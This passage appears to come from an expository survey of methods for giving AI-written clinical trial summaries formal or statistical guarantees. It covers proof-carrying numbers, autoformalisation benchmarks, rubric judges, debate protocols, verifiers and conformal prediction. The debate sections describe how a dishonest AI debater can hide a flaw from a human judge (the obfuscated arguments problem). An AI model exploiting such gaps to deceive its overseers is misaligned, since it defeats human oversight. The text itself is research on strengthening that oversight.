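A third method lets the model write freely and checks its numbers before the reader sees them. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, designed such a protocol at the World Bank:

1. A database supplies a set of claims, each with an identifier, a description, a value and a unit.
2. The model attaches a claim's identifier to each number it writes.
3. A verifier looks up the identifier and compares the number with the claim's value, under a policy that somebody has chosen. The policy may demand equality or allow rounding, other units such as thousands, or a margin of error if the text says "about".
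4. The display puts a mark beside each number that passes. A number that fails gets a warning, and one without an identifier gets no mark.

Solatorio proves that every marked number matches some claim under the policy, and that the verifier never marks a number with a missing or invalid identifier. The model can't fake a mark by typing a tick, because the display adds the marks itself. Making the policy stricter can only reduce the set of marked numbers.

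The choice of policy matters because a loose one can let a misleading number through. In the invented trial, the upper limit of the interval is 1.15. Solatorio's rounding rule rounds both numbers before comparing them. If the policy allowed rounding to whole numbers, a summary could give the upper limit as 0.95 and still receive a mark, because 0.95 and 1.15 both round to 1. The reported interval would then exclude 1 and appear to show that the drug works.

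Solatorio's guarantee covers single values in the database but not yet figures calculated from them, so "25% fewer" would need a claim of its own. The verifier also doesn't check that a sentence describes the claim it cites, so a count of serious adverse events could get a mark in a sentence about hospital admissions. Solatorio warns that readers may take the marks to mean that the whole answer is correct, and Summary B could have a mark beside every number.

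### The combined guarantee

These methods fit together. A template can write the lines on hospital admissions and harms, references can supply any figures in the comment, and constrained decoding can stop the model from typing digits of its own. The theorem would then be that, for every record t that satisfies P and every summary y that the system releases:

- the fixed lines give the correct value(t, g, o, k), after rounding, for each group, outcome and statistic on a list
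- the serious adverse events in both groups appear before the comment
- every figure written in digits in the comment is a copy of some value in the record
- y has at most n words

This is the "for every x" statement with δ = 0 and a partial specification in place of S. Proving it doesn't require analysing the neural network, because it holds whatever the model writes. But it relies on the copying program, the decoder and the display working correctly, and on the record being accurate.

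The system could never release B on its own, because B omits harms. But its comment could still be B's first sentence, or "The drug keeps patients out of hospital and is well tolerated", which contains no digits. A designer could limit the comment to a list of approved sentences or remove it, but either change would turn the system back into a template and leave the model little to do.

### Critics and replies

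Two critics have argued that proofs of this kind leave the hardest part of the problem unsolved, because a proof is only about a model of the world. Smith made this objection in 1985, and Andrew Dickson, whom *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes at length, makes it too. Dickson gives the example of the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that the lander's software would run as designed, but nobody had proved that the rover would land. He doesn't expect anyone to build a chatbot with a proof that it will never misinform people.

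Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a similar complaint in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A developer who proves a system safe relative to a world model and a specification has only moved the problem "around a bit", because someone must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong, but still supports formal verification as one method among several and objects mainly to exaggerated claims for it.

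*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model but argues that an inexact model can be enough if it is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps more. For example, a model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can be correct without predicting the temperature, and that may be enough to prove a machine safe. The reply also points out that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down where other people can challenge them.

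Overapproximation works better for modelling a machine than for modelling a reader. Nobody can predict exactly how a doctor will read a summary, so a cautious model might assume that she could skip any sentence. But then even A would fail, because a doctor who read only its last sentence would learn only that symptoms improved. Almost every summary longer than one sentence would fail in the same way. A less cautious model would need evidence about how doctors read.

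The reply concedes this part of the argument. It recommends the approach for power grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood, but not for chatbots, because in a domain as open as natural language "formally specifying safety seems intractable".

The partly provable summariser avoids most of Dickson's objection, since its theorem relates a record to a text and needs no model of the doctor. The complaint about moving the problem is harder to avoid, because someone still has to decide which harms go in the fixed lines and what the model may say in the comment, and the proof doesn't help with either decision.

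### The Safeguarded AI programme

Since mid-2024, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding a large programme, Safeguarded AI, to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple designed it to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. He also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

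In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought that many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway. ARIA decided instead to expand the programme's toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

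By May 2026 Nora Ammann was directing the programme. She says in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme moved the £18 million meant for machine learning into the toolkit. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. It is due to end in late 2027.

Ammann gives two reasons for starting the programme's applications with cybersecurity: AI is making attacks more dangerous, and an earlier American programme showed that verified components, including seL4, could withstand sustained attack by expert testers. Software of this kind also has most of the features Galois listed as marks of a good specification. The programme's list of possible later applications includes optimising clinical trials, but not summarising their results.

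Under the new plan, the difficulty moves to the specifications, as the critics said it would. As AI takes over the work of finding proofs, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully. The programme is therefore paying for tools that help people write specifications and that look for surprising cases the specifications would allow. If a draft specification required only correct numbers and true sentences, such a tool could show a doctor summary B and ask whether she would accept it.

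## The view that AI can turn ordinary language into a specification

A doctor can say what she wants from a summary far more easily than she can write it in logic. If a language model could translate her request into logic, a solver or a proof checker could then check whether a summary satisfies it.

Autoformalisation is the machine translation of ordinary language into a formal one. Szegedy (2020), in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, argued that it was a promising way for AI to learn general reasoning in mathematics and computer science. Szegedy also expected it to change programming. Someone would describe a task in plain words, and the system would simultaneously produce the formal specification, the code and a proof that the code was correct.

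*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) addresses requests for software, which usually leave things out, whereas autoformalisation translates a text that is already complete, such as a theorem. For example, "remove duplicates" could turn the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 4 or into 1, 3, 4, depending on whether the user wants to keep one copy of the 2. Lahiri calls turning such requests into something checkable "intent formalisation". The result may be just a few tests, or a specification so complete that a program can generate correct code from it. In one project of the second kind, AI agents translated the prose of internet standards into verified parsers for 20 network formats.

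### Sixteen readings of one sentence

Suppose the doctor asks for a summary that will "report every serious harm that was more common on the drug". A model might translate this as:

for every harm h in t: if Serious(h) and Rate(t, drug, h) > Rate(t, placebo, h), then y reports h

The formula looks faithful, but someone still has to define its terms, and a model that fills in the definitions will make several choices without mentioning them:

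| Words | One reading | Another reading | A case where the choice matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "serious" | meets the regulators' definition, which includes death, danger to life and hospital stays | severe, in a doctor's opinion | a week of severe migraine at home |
| "harm" | each medical term in the record | each group of related terms | four kinds of internal bleeding |
| "more" | any difference | a difference with p below 0.05 | 1 patient on the drug and none on placebo |
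| "common" | the number of patients affected | the number of events | 5 patients on the drug had one infection each, while 4 on placebo had 9 between them |

Two readings for each of four words give 16 specifications, and the choices interact. Suppose each of the four kinds of bleeding affected 2 of the 200 patients on the drug and nobody on placebo, and no patient had more than one kind. If each kind is a separate harm, p is about 0.5 for each, so the stricter reading of "more" would let the summary omit all four. If they count as one harm, it affected eight patients, p is about 0.007, and the summary must report it.

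A solver can work with any of the 16, so it won't reveal that the model picked the wrong one. (The doctor may not have a settled preference either, as Galois often found with its clients.)

Connecting the words to the data can also be harder than understanding the sentence. Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, measured the two steps separately for image classifiers. A user might ask whether the classifier would still recognise a bird with its beak covered. Language models picked out the object and the action from such sentences with 85% to 98% accuracy, but the best setting of the image detector found the object only 55% of the time. Trial records are probably easier, because companies already mark which events meet the regulators' definition of "serious", but this helps only if the doctor meant the same thing by the word.

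### How to test a translation

No program can compare a specification with what somebody has in mind. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the user's intent as the set of all programs that would satisfy her. Nobody can directly test whether a program belongs to the set, because only the user knows what she wants and she can't read the code. The doctor is better placed to check a summary, since she can read it and judge it against the record.

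One can therefore test a specification on examples. Let T be a collection of inputs i, each paired with an output o that is known to be right. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, proposes two measures for a specification S:

- **Soundness:** S(i, o) should hold for every pair in T.
- **Completeness:** after someone alters the outputs to make them wrong, this is the fraction of the altered pairs that S rejects.

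A specification that accepts everything is perfectly sound and has a completeness of 0.

Lahiri applied the measures to specifications that experts had already graded. One of them, which GPT-4 wrote and the experts gave the top grade, "strong", was for a program that finds the numbers two lists share. It required every number in the result to occur in both lists, with no repeats. For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the right answer is 4 and 5, but the specification also accepted 4 alone, 5 alone and an empty list. Its completeness was 0.6, and changing "if" to "if and only if" fixed it. Among the 64 specifications that Lahiri's tool could handle, at least two others graded "strong" were also too weak.

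One could test the doctor's sentence in this way by taking a good summary of a detailed record, deleting the mention of bleeding and checking that the specification now rejects it, but someone has to think of that test. Alternatively, one could have a model write several translations, S₁, S₂ and so on, and then search for a record t and a summary y on which two of them disagree. A solver can do this search for rules about counts. It might find the record with the infections, and the doctor would only have to say whether a summary of it must mention them. If each answer eliminated half of the remaining translations, four answers would be enough to choose between 16.

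TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, does something similar for code. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they behave differently and asks the user whether a particular output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%.

However, this method can't reveal an assumption that all the translations share. If every translation counts only the harms that occurred while patients were taking the drug, they will all exclude a heart attack that occurred a week after the last dose, and comparing them will show no difference.

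The user can also check the specification herself if it is readable. Councilman and colleagues built Astrogator for Ansible, a language for configuring computers. Astrogator's formal queries are close to plain English, so the user can confirm one before the system checks any code against it. On 21 tasks, it verified correct code in 83% of cases and caught incorrect code in 92%. A similar query for the doctor might be "Name each event marked serious that affected more patients on the drug than on placebo". She could correct that without knowing formal logic, though she would still have to notice what was missing.

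### When a proof succeeds for the wrong reason

Suppose a model writes a summary that leaves out strokes, which affected 3 patients on the drug and 1 on placebo. Another model, given this summary, then translates the doctor's sentence as "report every serious harm that affected at least five patients on the drug". The summary passes, but a faithful specification would have rejected it.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested how often this happens with programs. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 500 correct and 903 wrong. Each of three language models received the contest problem and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification. A verifier then tried to prove that the program met the specification.

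| Model | Correct programs that passed | Wrong programs that passed | Wrong programs given a faithful specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 24.6% |

With GPT-5.4-mini, a correct program was only about 1.6 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so a successful proof was weak evidence that the program was right. With GPT-5.5, the ratio was about 7. When a wrong program passed, the specification was sometimes too weak to exclude the bug, but more often it wrongly required the buggy behaviour.

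The experiment also shows why counting successful proofs is a poor way to grade specifications. One problem defined a growing diamond of squares step by step and asked how many squares it contains at stage n. The program correctly returned 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the program, it copied this formula into the specification, and the proof was immediate. When it also saw the problem, it wrote a specification that followed the step-by-step definition, and the verifier couldn't complete the proof. Counting proofs treats the second specification as a failure, even though it captures more of what the problem required.

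Current models probably write faithful specifications more often than the figure of about a quarter suggests. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning, and stronger models have appeared since. Their automatic check for faithfulness was also strict. In a sample of 50 specifications by GPT-5.5, it accepted 7, while human reviewers accepted 15. Letting the models revise their work raised the average from 25% to 29%. But adding several rounds of revision to the two-stage method made GPT-5.5's results slightly worse, possibly because some revisions moved the specification towards the faulty program.

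### Mathematical problems that changed in translation

Mathematical problems are usually more precise than requests for software, but translating them into formal language can still change their meaning. In an early experiment, reported in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues found that language models translated 25.3% of competition problems perfectly. Models have improved greatly since then, but slides from the Topos Institute (2026) still list "Is the formalization the same?" first among four challenges for large-scale autoformalisation. The advances of 2025 relied on translations that people had checked and corrected.

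The benchmark miniF2F contains 488 competition problems in both English and the proof language Lean. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found that the two versions differed for more than half the problems. Some Lean versions were much easier, for example because they covered only non-negative numbers when the English covered all real numbers. Sixteen problems were impossible to prove as stated.

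Ospanov and colleagues had one model translate each problem from English into Lean and another prove the translation. With the best pair of models, Lean accepted proofs for 77.5% of the test problems, but only 49.2% of the problems had a proof that answered the original question. After they corrected the benchmark, changing more than 300 Lean statements, the figures were 74.2% and 69.7%, so most of the gap had come from badly stated problems.

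Their work also gives a reason to be cautious about letting a language model approve translations. An automated judge rated about 97% of one system's translations as correct, while human reviewers accepted only 66%.

Sometimes the error is already in the English. In late 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a version of Erdős Problem 124, which is about writing whole numbers as sums of distinct powers. The proof was correct but surprisingly easy, because Paul Erdős had left out a key condition in two of the three papers where he stated the problem. Without it, the answer follows from a known result. A perfect translation of the problem from either of those two papers would still have missed the harder question. The doctor's request could go wrong in the same way if she forgot to mention rare but fatal harms.

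### Better specifications through testing

Other experiments give very different success rates, partly because they measure different things. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) asked 25 openly available models to write 26 specifications in TLA+, a language that engineers use to describe systems of many cooperating computers. They tried four styles of prompt. With the best style for each measure, 26.6% of attempts had valid syntax and 8.6% passed a model checker, a program that explores every state a small version of the system can reach. GPT-5, which they tested with one style, wrote valid syntax for all 26 specifications, and 7 of them passed the model checker.

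These results are weak evidence about current models. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and faults in the test set-up, such as missing files, caused most of the failures in three of the four styles. Even a pass doesn't show that the specification matches the English, because the model checker doesn't take the English as input.

In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested model-written specifications against example outputs for 164 small programming tasks, with an average of 756 right outputs and 10 wrong ones per task. A specification succeeded if a model could prove that it accepted every right output and could not prove that it accepted any wrong one. The six models succeeded on 1.2% to 28.0% of tasks. But even with specifications written by human experts, the strongest prover could show that the specification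 accepted every right output for only 30.5% of tasks. The best model was therefore close to the experts, and the low scores mostly reflect how hard the proofs were.

The most encouraging result comes from Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*. Their system, VeriSpecGen, makes testing part of the writing:

1. A language model splits the request into small requirements. "Find the most frequent element", for example, needs a rule for ties.
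2. It writes tests for each requirement, including wrong outputs and inputs that the specification should refuse.
3. It writes a specification in Lean, and a proof tool tries to settle every test.
4. If a test fails, the model rewrites only the part of the specification that belongs to the same requirement.
5. Once everything passes, the model tries to invent new tests that break the specification.

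With Claude Opus 4.5, VeriSpecGen scored 86.6% on a benchmark of programming tasks. Across the models tested, it beat simpler methods by up to 31.8 percentage points. Ye and colleagues made about 344,000 training examples from records of the process, and training on these raised the scores of two smaller models by 62% and 106%. The 86.6% isn't directly comparable with the 26% for GPT-5.5 on wrong C programs, but it suggests that models can write good specifications when they have a reliable way to check which outputs are right.

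### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon has sold a system based on this kind of translation since August 2025. A company uploads a document, such as its policy on parental leave, to Automated Reasoning checks, part of Amazon's Bedrock service for building AI applications. A language model extracts a list of variables and a set of logical rules. Each variable is true or false, a number, or one of several named options. A rule might be:

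if fullTime and monthsEmployed ≥ 12, then eligible

The company's staff can correct the rules and test them on sample questions. When a chatbot later answers an employee's question, a language model translates the question and answer into values for the variables, and a solver checks these against the rules. The answer is valid if it follows from the rules, invalid if it contradicts them, and "satisfiable" if it is consistent with them but doesn't follow. For every answer, the system compares several translations and flags the answer as ambiguous if they disagree too much.

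The example rule has the same weakness as GPT-4's specification for shared numbers. If the chatbot tells a full-time employee who has worked there for eight months that she is eligible, the answer doesn't contradict the rule, because the rule doesn't make anyone ineligible. Changing "if" to "if and only if" would make the answer invalid.

For trial summaries, such a policy could require mentionsHarms to be true whenever more patients had serious adverse events on the drug than on placebo. This rule would catch summary B. But "every serious harm" is harder to express with a fixed list of variables, because each harm would need its own variables and nobody can list an unexpected harm in advance. The policy could also require a variable called misleading to be false, but then the language model that sets the variable would be making the whole judgement, and the solver would add nothing.

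### From programs to summaries

The evidence from programs applies directly to part of the doctor's request. One can split her sentence in two:

MustReport(t) = the set of serious harms that were more common on the drug

for every h in MustReport(t): y reports h

MustReport is an ordinary program that reads a structured record and returns a list. A model can write a specification for it, a programmer can run the program on thousands of records, and the doctor can look at the cases where two versions return different lists. This part of the translation only needs to be done once, so it is worth several hours of an expert's time.

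The condition "y reports h" is different because y is in English. Unlike the output of a sorting program, every new summary needs a person or a model to interpret it, usually without an expert to check the interpretation. If a model interprets each claim correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will misread at least one claim in about 10% of summaries that contain ten claims (1 − 0.99^10). A template avoids the problem by printing everything in MustReport itself, but then a program has written that part of the summary.

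Tests for summaries also take much more human work. VeriSpecGen gets the correct output for each test by running a reference program that already does the task. No such program exists for good summaries, so a person would have to judge the examples. Yang and colleagues used 123,981 correct outputs. A doctor spending five minutes on each of that many summaries would need more than 10,000 hours. A few hundred well-chosen summaries might still expose the worst mistakes in a specification.

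Wrong examples are also harder to make for summaries than for sorting. Removing a number from a correctly sorted list always makes it wrong, so a program can generate any number of bad outputs that way. But removing the sentence about symptoms from summary A may still leave a good summary. Swapping the drug and placebo figures would make it wrong, so automatic changes can test the condition on numbers much better than the condition on importance.

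Wang and colleagues point out that contest problems are also more detailed than most requests for software. They are far more detailed than "give me a fair summary of this trial". The translation approach is therefore most promising for rules that mainly concern the record, such as which harms a summary must include. The rule "Don't make the drug look better than it is" has no equivalent of MustReport, so a model asked to translate it would have to invent a definition for the doctor to approve.

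Some researchers would leave such instructions in English. Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, have a language model describe in words what each part of a program requires and guarantees, and then check the parts against those descriptions. They call their early results promising, though the method didn't help with every kind of program. Wang and colleagues also tried a method that reasons about programs in ordinary language. With GPT-5.5, it distinguished correct programs from wrong ones with about 91% accuracy, averaged over the two groups. The method that used formal specifications did much worse, mainly because the verifier failed to prove that many correct programs were correct.

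## The view that judgement can serve as the specification

A doctor who can't define "misleading" can still reject summary B when she sees it next to the trial record. Some researchers would therefore use her verdict in place of a definition. If J is the judge, the specification becomes

S(x, y): J accepts y as a summary of x

A specification based on J's judgement covers importance, the reader's impression and anything else J cares about. It is also formal, provided that J would give one definite answer for each x and y. A proof can then treat J as an oracle, which means taking J's answers as given.

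### Panels, reward models and rubrics

J can be a group of people, a trained program or a checklist that a language model applies:

| Form of J | S(x, y) holds when | What one can check |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | at least 4 of 5 doctors accept y | the failure rate, from a random sample |
| Reward model | r(x, y) ≥ τ | every output, immediately |
| Rubric with an LLM judge | y earns at least a share τ of the marks | every output, one criterion at a time |

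A panel is too slow to read every summary, but it can check a random sample. If the system's failure rate were 1% or more, the panel would accept all of 300 randomly chosen summaries less than 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). Acceptance of all 300 is therefore good evidence about the average record, though not about every record.

To build a reward model, developers usually show people pairs of summaries and ask which is better. The model then learns scores that fit the formula

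probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

so a lead of two points means that about 88% prefer y₁. Only the difference between scores matters. Adding 10 to the score of every summary of one record would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the comparisons show which summary is better but not whether either is good enough. Someone has to choose the pass mark τ separately. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, add that reward models tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting.

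They use rubrics instead. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, decides whether y meets each criterion j. If it does, c_j is 1, and otherwise 0. With weights w_j, the score is

r(x, y) = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here is a possible rubric for the invented trial, using their weights for essential (1.0), important (0.7) and optional (0.3) criteria and for pitfalls to avoid (0.9):

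| Criterion | Weight | A | B | A without the harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives hospital admissions in each group | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives serious adverse events in each group | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the interval for the risk ratio | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reports the symptom score | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids suggesting that the drug prevents admissions | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.74 |

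A summary that leaves out the harms would pass if the pass mark were 0.7, because its merits make up for the omission, but it would fail if the pass mark were 0.8.

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each medical question, then used the rubrics to train a small model. This model scored up to 31% higher on a benchmark of clinical conversations than one trained on a single mark out of ten from an LLM judge. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", worked less well because it left out what each question required. In a separate comparison, a model trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8%. Training with machine-written rubrics produced a score of 35.9% if the model that wrote them had seen a reference answer, but 32.0% if it hadn't. The machine-written rubrics evidently got part of their standard from the reference answers.

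A rubric shows which criterion a summary failed, but the criteria are still written in English. *Autorubric* (2026) therefore calls rubric rewards "interpretable but not deterministically verifiable".

Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, show why omissions matter in medicine. Patients who once received the cancer drug bleomycin can suffer severe lung damage, even years later, from the high oxygen levels that are routine under general anaesthetic. A risk assessment that fails to mention bleomycin can look complete. They say the only way to find such omissions so far is to compare the text with its source by hand. They suggest using several weighted measures and calling in a person when the evaluators disagree, but this won't help if all the evaluators miss the same thing.

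### Debate before a human judge

If people are the most trustworthy judges but also the most expensive, the question is how few of their judgements are enough. Theorists have studied a similar question since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true by answering the verifier's questions. Theorists have proved that a weak verifier can check enormous computations this way.

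But those theorems apply only to tasks with a precise mathematical definition. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) say in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the main ones are false if the computation can consult an oracle that nobody can see inside, such as a doctor's judgement. They avoid this problem by adding a second prover that competes with the first.

Suppose a trial record lists 300 kinds of adverse event and the summary must report every one that the doctor considers important. On her own, she would have to answer 300 questions. With two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, she answers one:

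1. Alice predicts the doctor's answers to all 300 questions and concludes that the summary reports every important harm.
2. Bob either accepts this or points to one mistake, such as Alice's prediction that the doctor considers strokes unimportant.
3. The doctor answers that question. If she agrees with Alice, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.

If the summary were B, Bob would win by pointing to the missing harms.

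The general theorem covers any procedure of T steps, some of which may consult the judge. The honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and needs only about T log T steps. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

Real judges vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version in which the oracle answers "yes" with some probability. In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes one study and predicts that 75% of people would find it clearly flawed. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

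The number of judgements this version needs depends on how sensitive the procedure is. A procedure has sensitivity K if shifting the probabilities of all the judge's answers by at most ε shifts the probability of its final result by less than Kε. The number of judgements grows in proportion to K². In the published protocol, it is about 20 million when K = 1, though a version checked by computer uses different constants. If a summary fails whenever any one of the 300 answers goes wrong, K is about 300 and the number rises 90,000-fold, so asking all 300 questions directly would take far fewer judgements.

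Both versions assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and that Alice can write out an argument that people could have checked in full, given enough time. Both also assume that the judge's answers are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the judge is wrong about some questions.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can check a computation with m basic steps by reading log₂(m) + 3 bits. For about a million steps, that is 23 bits. Bob uses 20 to say where the mistake is, and the judge reads three of Alice's values to check it. But the theorem assumes all-powerful debaters and a fixed function that everyone already knows, so it can't help anyone who is still looking for S.

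### Flaws that nobody can find

Writing out a whole argument can take a long time. In other protocols, Alice divides her claim into a few parts, Bob challenges one of them, and Alice then divides that part again. This is much quicker, but it allows Alice to hide a flaw.

Suppose Alice claims that a certain number is prime, when it is the product of two enormous primes. Bob runs a fast test and learns that she is wrong. Alice then splits her claim into ten smaller ones, each stating that the number has no factor in a certain range. To show which of these is false, Bob would have to find a factor, and no known method would let him do that in a reasonable time. He therefore loses the debate even though he knows that her claim is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

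In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) let Bob give each part a probability of being true. Alice must then say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. Her reward is proportional to his error. If one part in ten is false and neither of them knows which, Bob can say 90% for each. Alice will probably pick a true part, so he is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, he is off by at most 0.01. After the last division, a human judges one small question.

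The theorem assumes that Alice knows the answer to every question that comes up. It also requires the argument to be stable, meaning that if each part has at most an ε probability of being misjudged, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of changing. For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. Reversing the majority would require overturning a quarter of those positive studies, so ρ is 4.

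Let d be the number of levels. If both assumptions hold for all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of inputs, and training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice has chosen her best strategy knowing that Bob will respond as well as he can, then Alice answers correctly with probability above

1 − 5ε

With ε = 0.01, ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 95%, but each assumption may fail for only about 4 inputs in 100,000. (These are the conditions in the corrected version of July 2026. An earlier version defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong.)

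If an argument is unstable, an honest Alice may lose, but a dishonest one still can't win on average. When the protocol errs, it therefore tends to reject good summaries rather than accept bad ones. It is also a poor fit for a strict checklist. If a summary meets all q required conditions, an ε chance of misjudging each one can add up to a qε chance of misjudging the summary, so ρ = q. The protocol saves the most work when ρ is much smaller than q.

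### One prover and a verifier

Debate also needs two models of similar ability and a training process in which honesty wins. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that this is realistic and try to use only one model. They cite a proof that this is impossible in general, because the verifier must check all of the judge's answers if the result depends on all of them.

Random checks can catch a false result if the true result would stay the same when a small share of the judge's answers are wrong. If that share is 5%, a model would have to misreport more than 5% of the answers to get a false result accepted, and 90 random checks would miss all of these less than 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues think that anyone relying on human judgement should want this tolerance anyway, because people make mistakes. Asking several people and taking the majority answer could provide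 it. But a single missing harm can make a summary dangerous, and one answer out of 300 about harms is only 0.3%, which falls within the 5% tolerance.

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to answer a question and then prove its answer to a verification algorithm V. They require V to be sound, meaning that it accepts any wrong answer to any input with probability at most s, whichever model produces the proof. If V accepts the model's answers on an average share β of inputs, the model must answer at least a share β − s of all inputs correctly.

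With β = 0.95 and s = 0.001, that is 94.9%. V would reject nearly all the wrong answers, whereas an ordinary model with the same accuracy would not indicate which answers were wrong.

Someone has to write V for the particular task and prove it sound. Amit and colleagues call V the "anchor of trust", and they tested their method on simple arithmetic, where the right answer is well defined. One could write V for the numbers in a summary once they are in a fixed format. But S as a whole has no definition from which to prove V sound.

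Using J as the verifier doesn't solve this. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes the verifier carries out every check exactly. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a language model working near the limit of its competence may reject a valid argument or miss a flaw. The paper therefore measures how well such a verifier separates reliable answers from unreliable ones, and claims no formal guarantee. For human verifiers, it cites earlier work that assumes people can find the errors before they get tired.

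### Calibration with 99 labelled summaries

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, needs neither debaters nor a sound verifier. It needs a set of examples that experts have labelled. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use it to remove doubtful claims from model-written text. Let n be the number of labelled examples and α the error allowance. For trial summaries, with n = 99 and α = 10%, the method could work as follows:

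1. Collect 99 trial records of the kind the system will later summarise, and have the model write a draft summary of each.
2. Split each draft into claims and give every claim a confidence score. For example, the model could write five more drafts and count how many repeat the claim.
3. Have experts mark each claim as supported by the record or not.
4. For each draft, note the highest score of any unsupported claim. Call this r, and let r = 0 if the experts supported every claim.
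5. Sort the 99 values of r and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest.
6. From each new draft, delete every claim that scores no higher than the cut-off.

If the new record is of the same kind as the other 99, its r is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking (assuming no ties). It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If it is, r is no higher than the cut-off, so step 6 deletes every unsupported claim. In general, the probability that no unsupported claim remains is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or between 90% and 91% here.

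Suppose the 90th smallest value is 0.72 and the model drafts a new summary of the invented trial:

| Claim | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 200 patients on the drug and 40 of 200 on placebo went into hospital | 0.97 | kept |
| Symptoms improved more on the drug | 0.93 | kept |
| 24 patients on the drug and 12 on placebo had serious adverse events | 0.70 | deleted |
| The drug prevents hospital admissions | 0.55 | deleted |

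The method removes the unsupported claim, but it also removes the information about harms, leaving a summary much like B. The guarantee covers only unsupported claims, so an empty summary would also satisfy it.

Mohri and Hashimoto tried the method on GPT-4, a leading model at the time. The share of short biographies with no false claims rose from about 30% to 80%, but the method deleted roughly half the claims. For mathematics problems, the share rose from 75% to 95%.

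### Guaranteeing the important content

Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, adapt the method to prevent omissions. Their summaries consist of sentences copied from the source. Experts mark the important sentences in each calibration document, and a model gives every sentence an importance score. For each document, the researchers record the lowest score given to an important sentence, because a higher cut-off would drop that sentence from the summary.

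The cut-off must now be low enough, so it is the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest value, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 99 documents and a 10% allowance, that is the 10th smallest. The summary of a new document keeps every sentence that scores at least this much. By the same ranking argument, it includes all the important sentences with a probability of at least 90%. One can also require only a share β of them, such as 80%.

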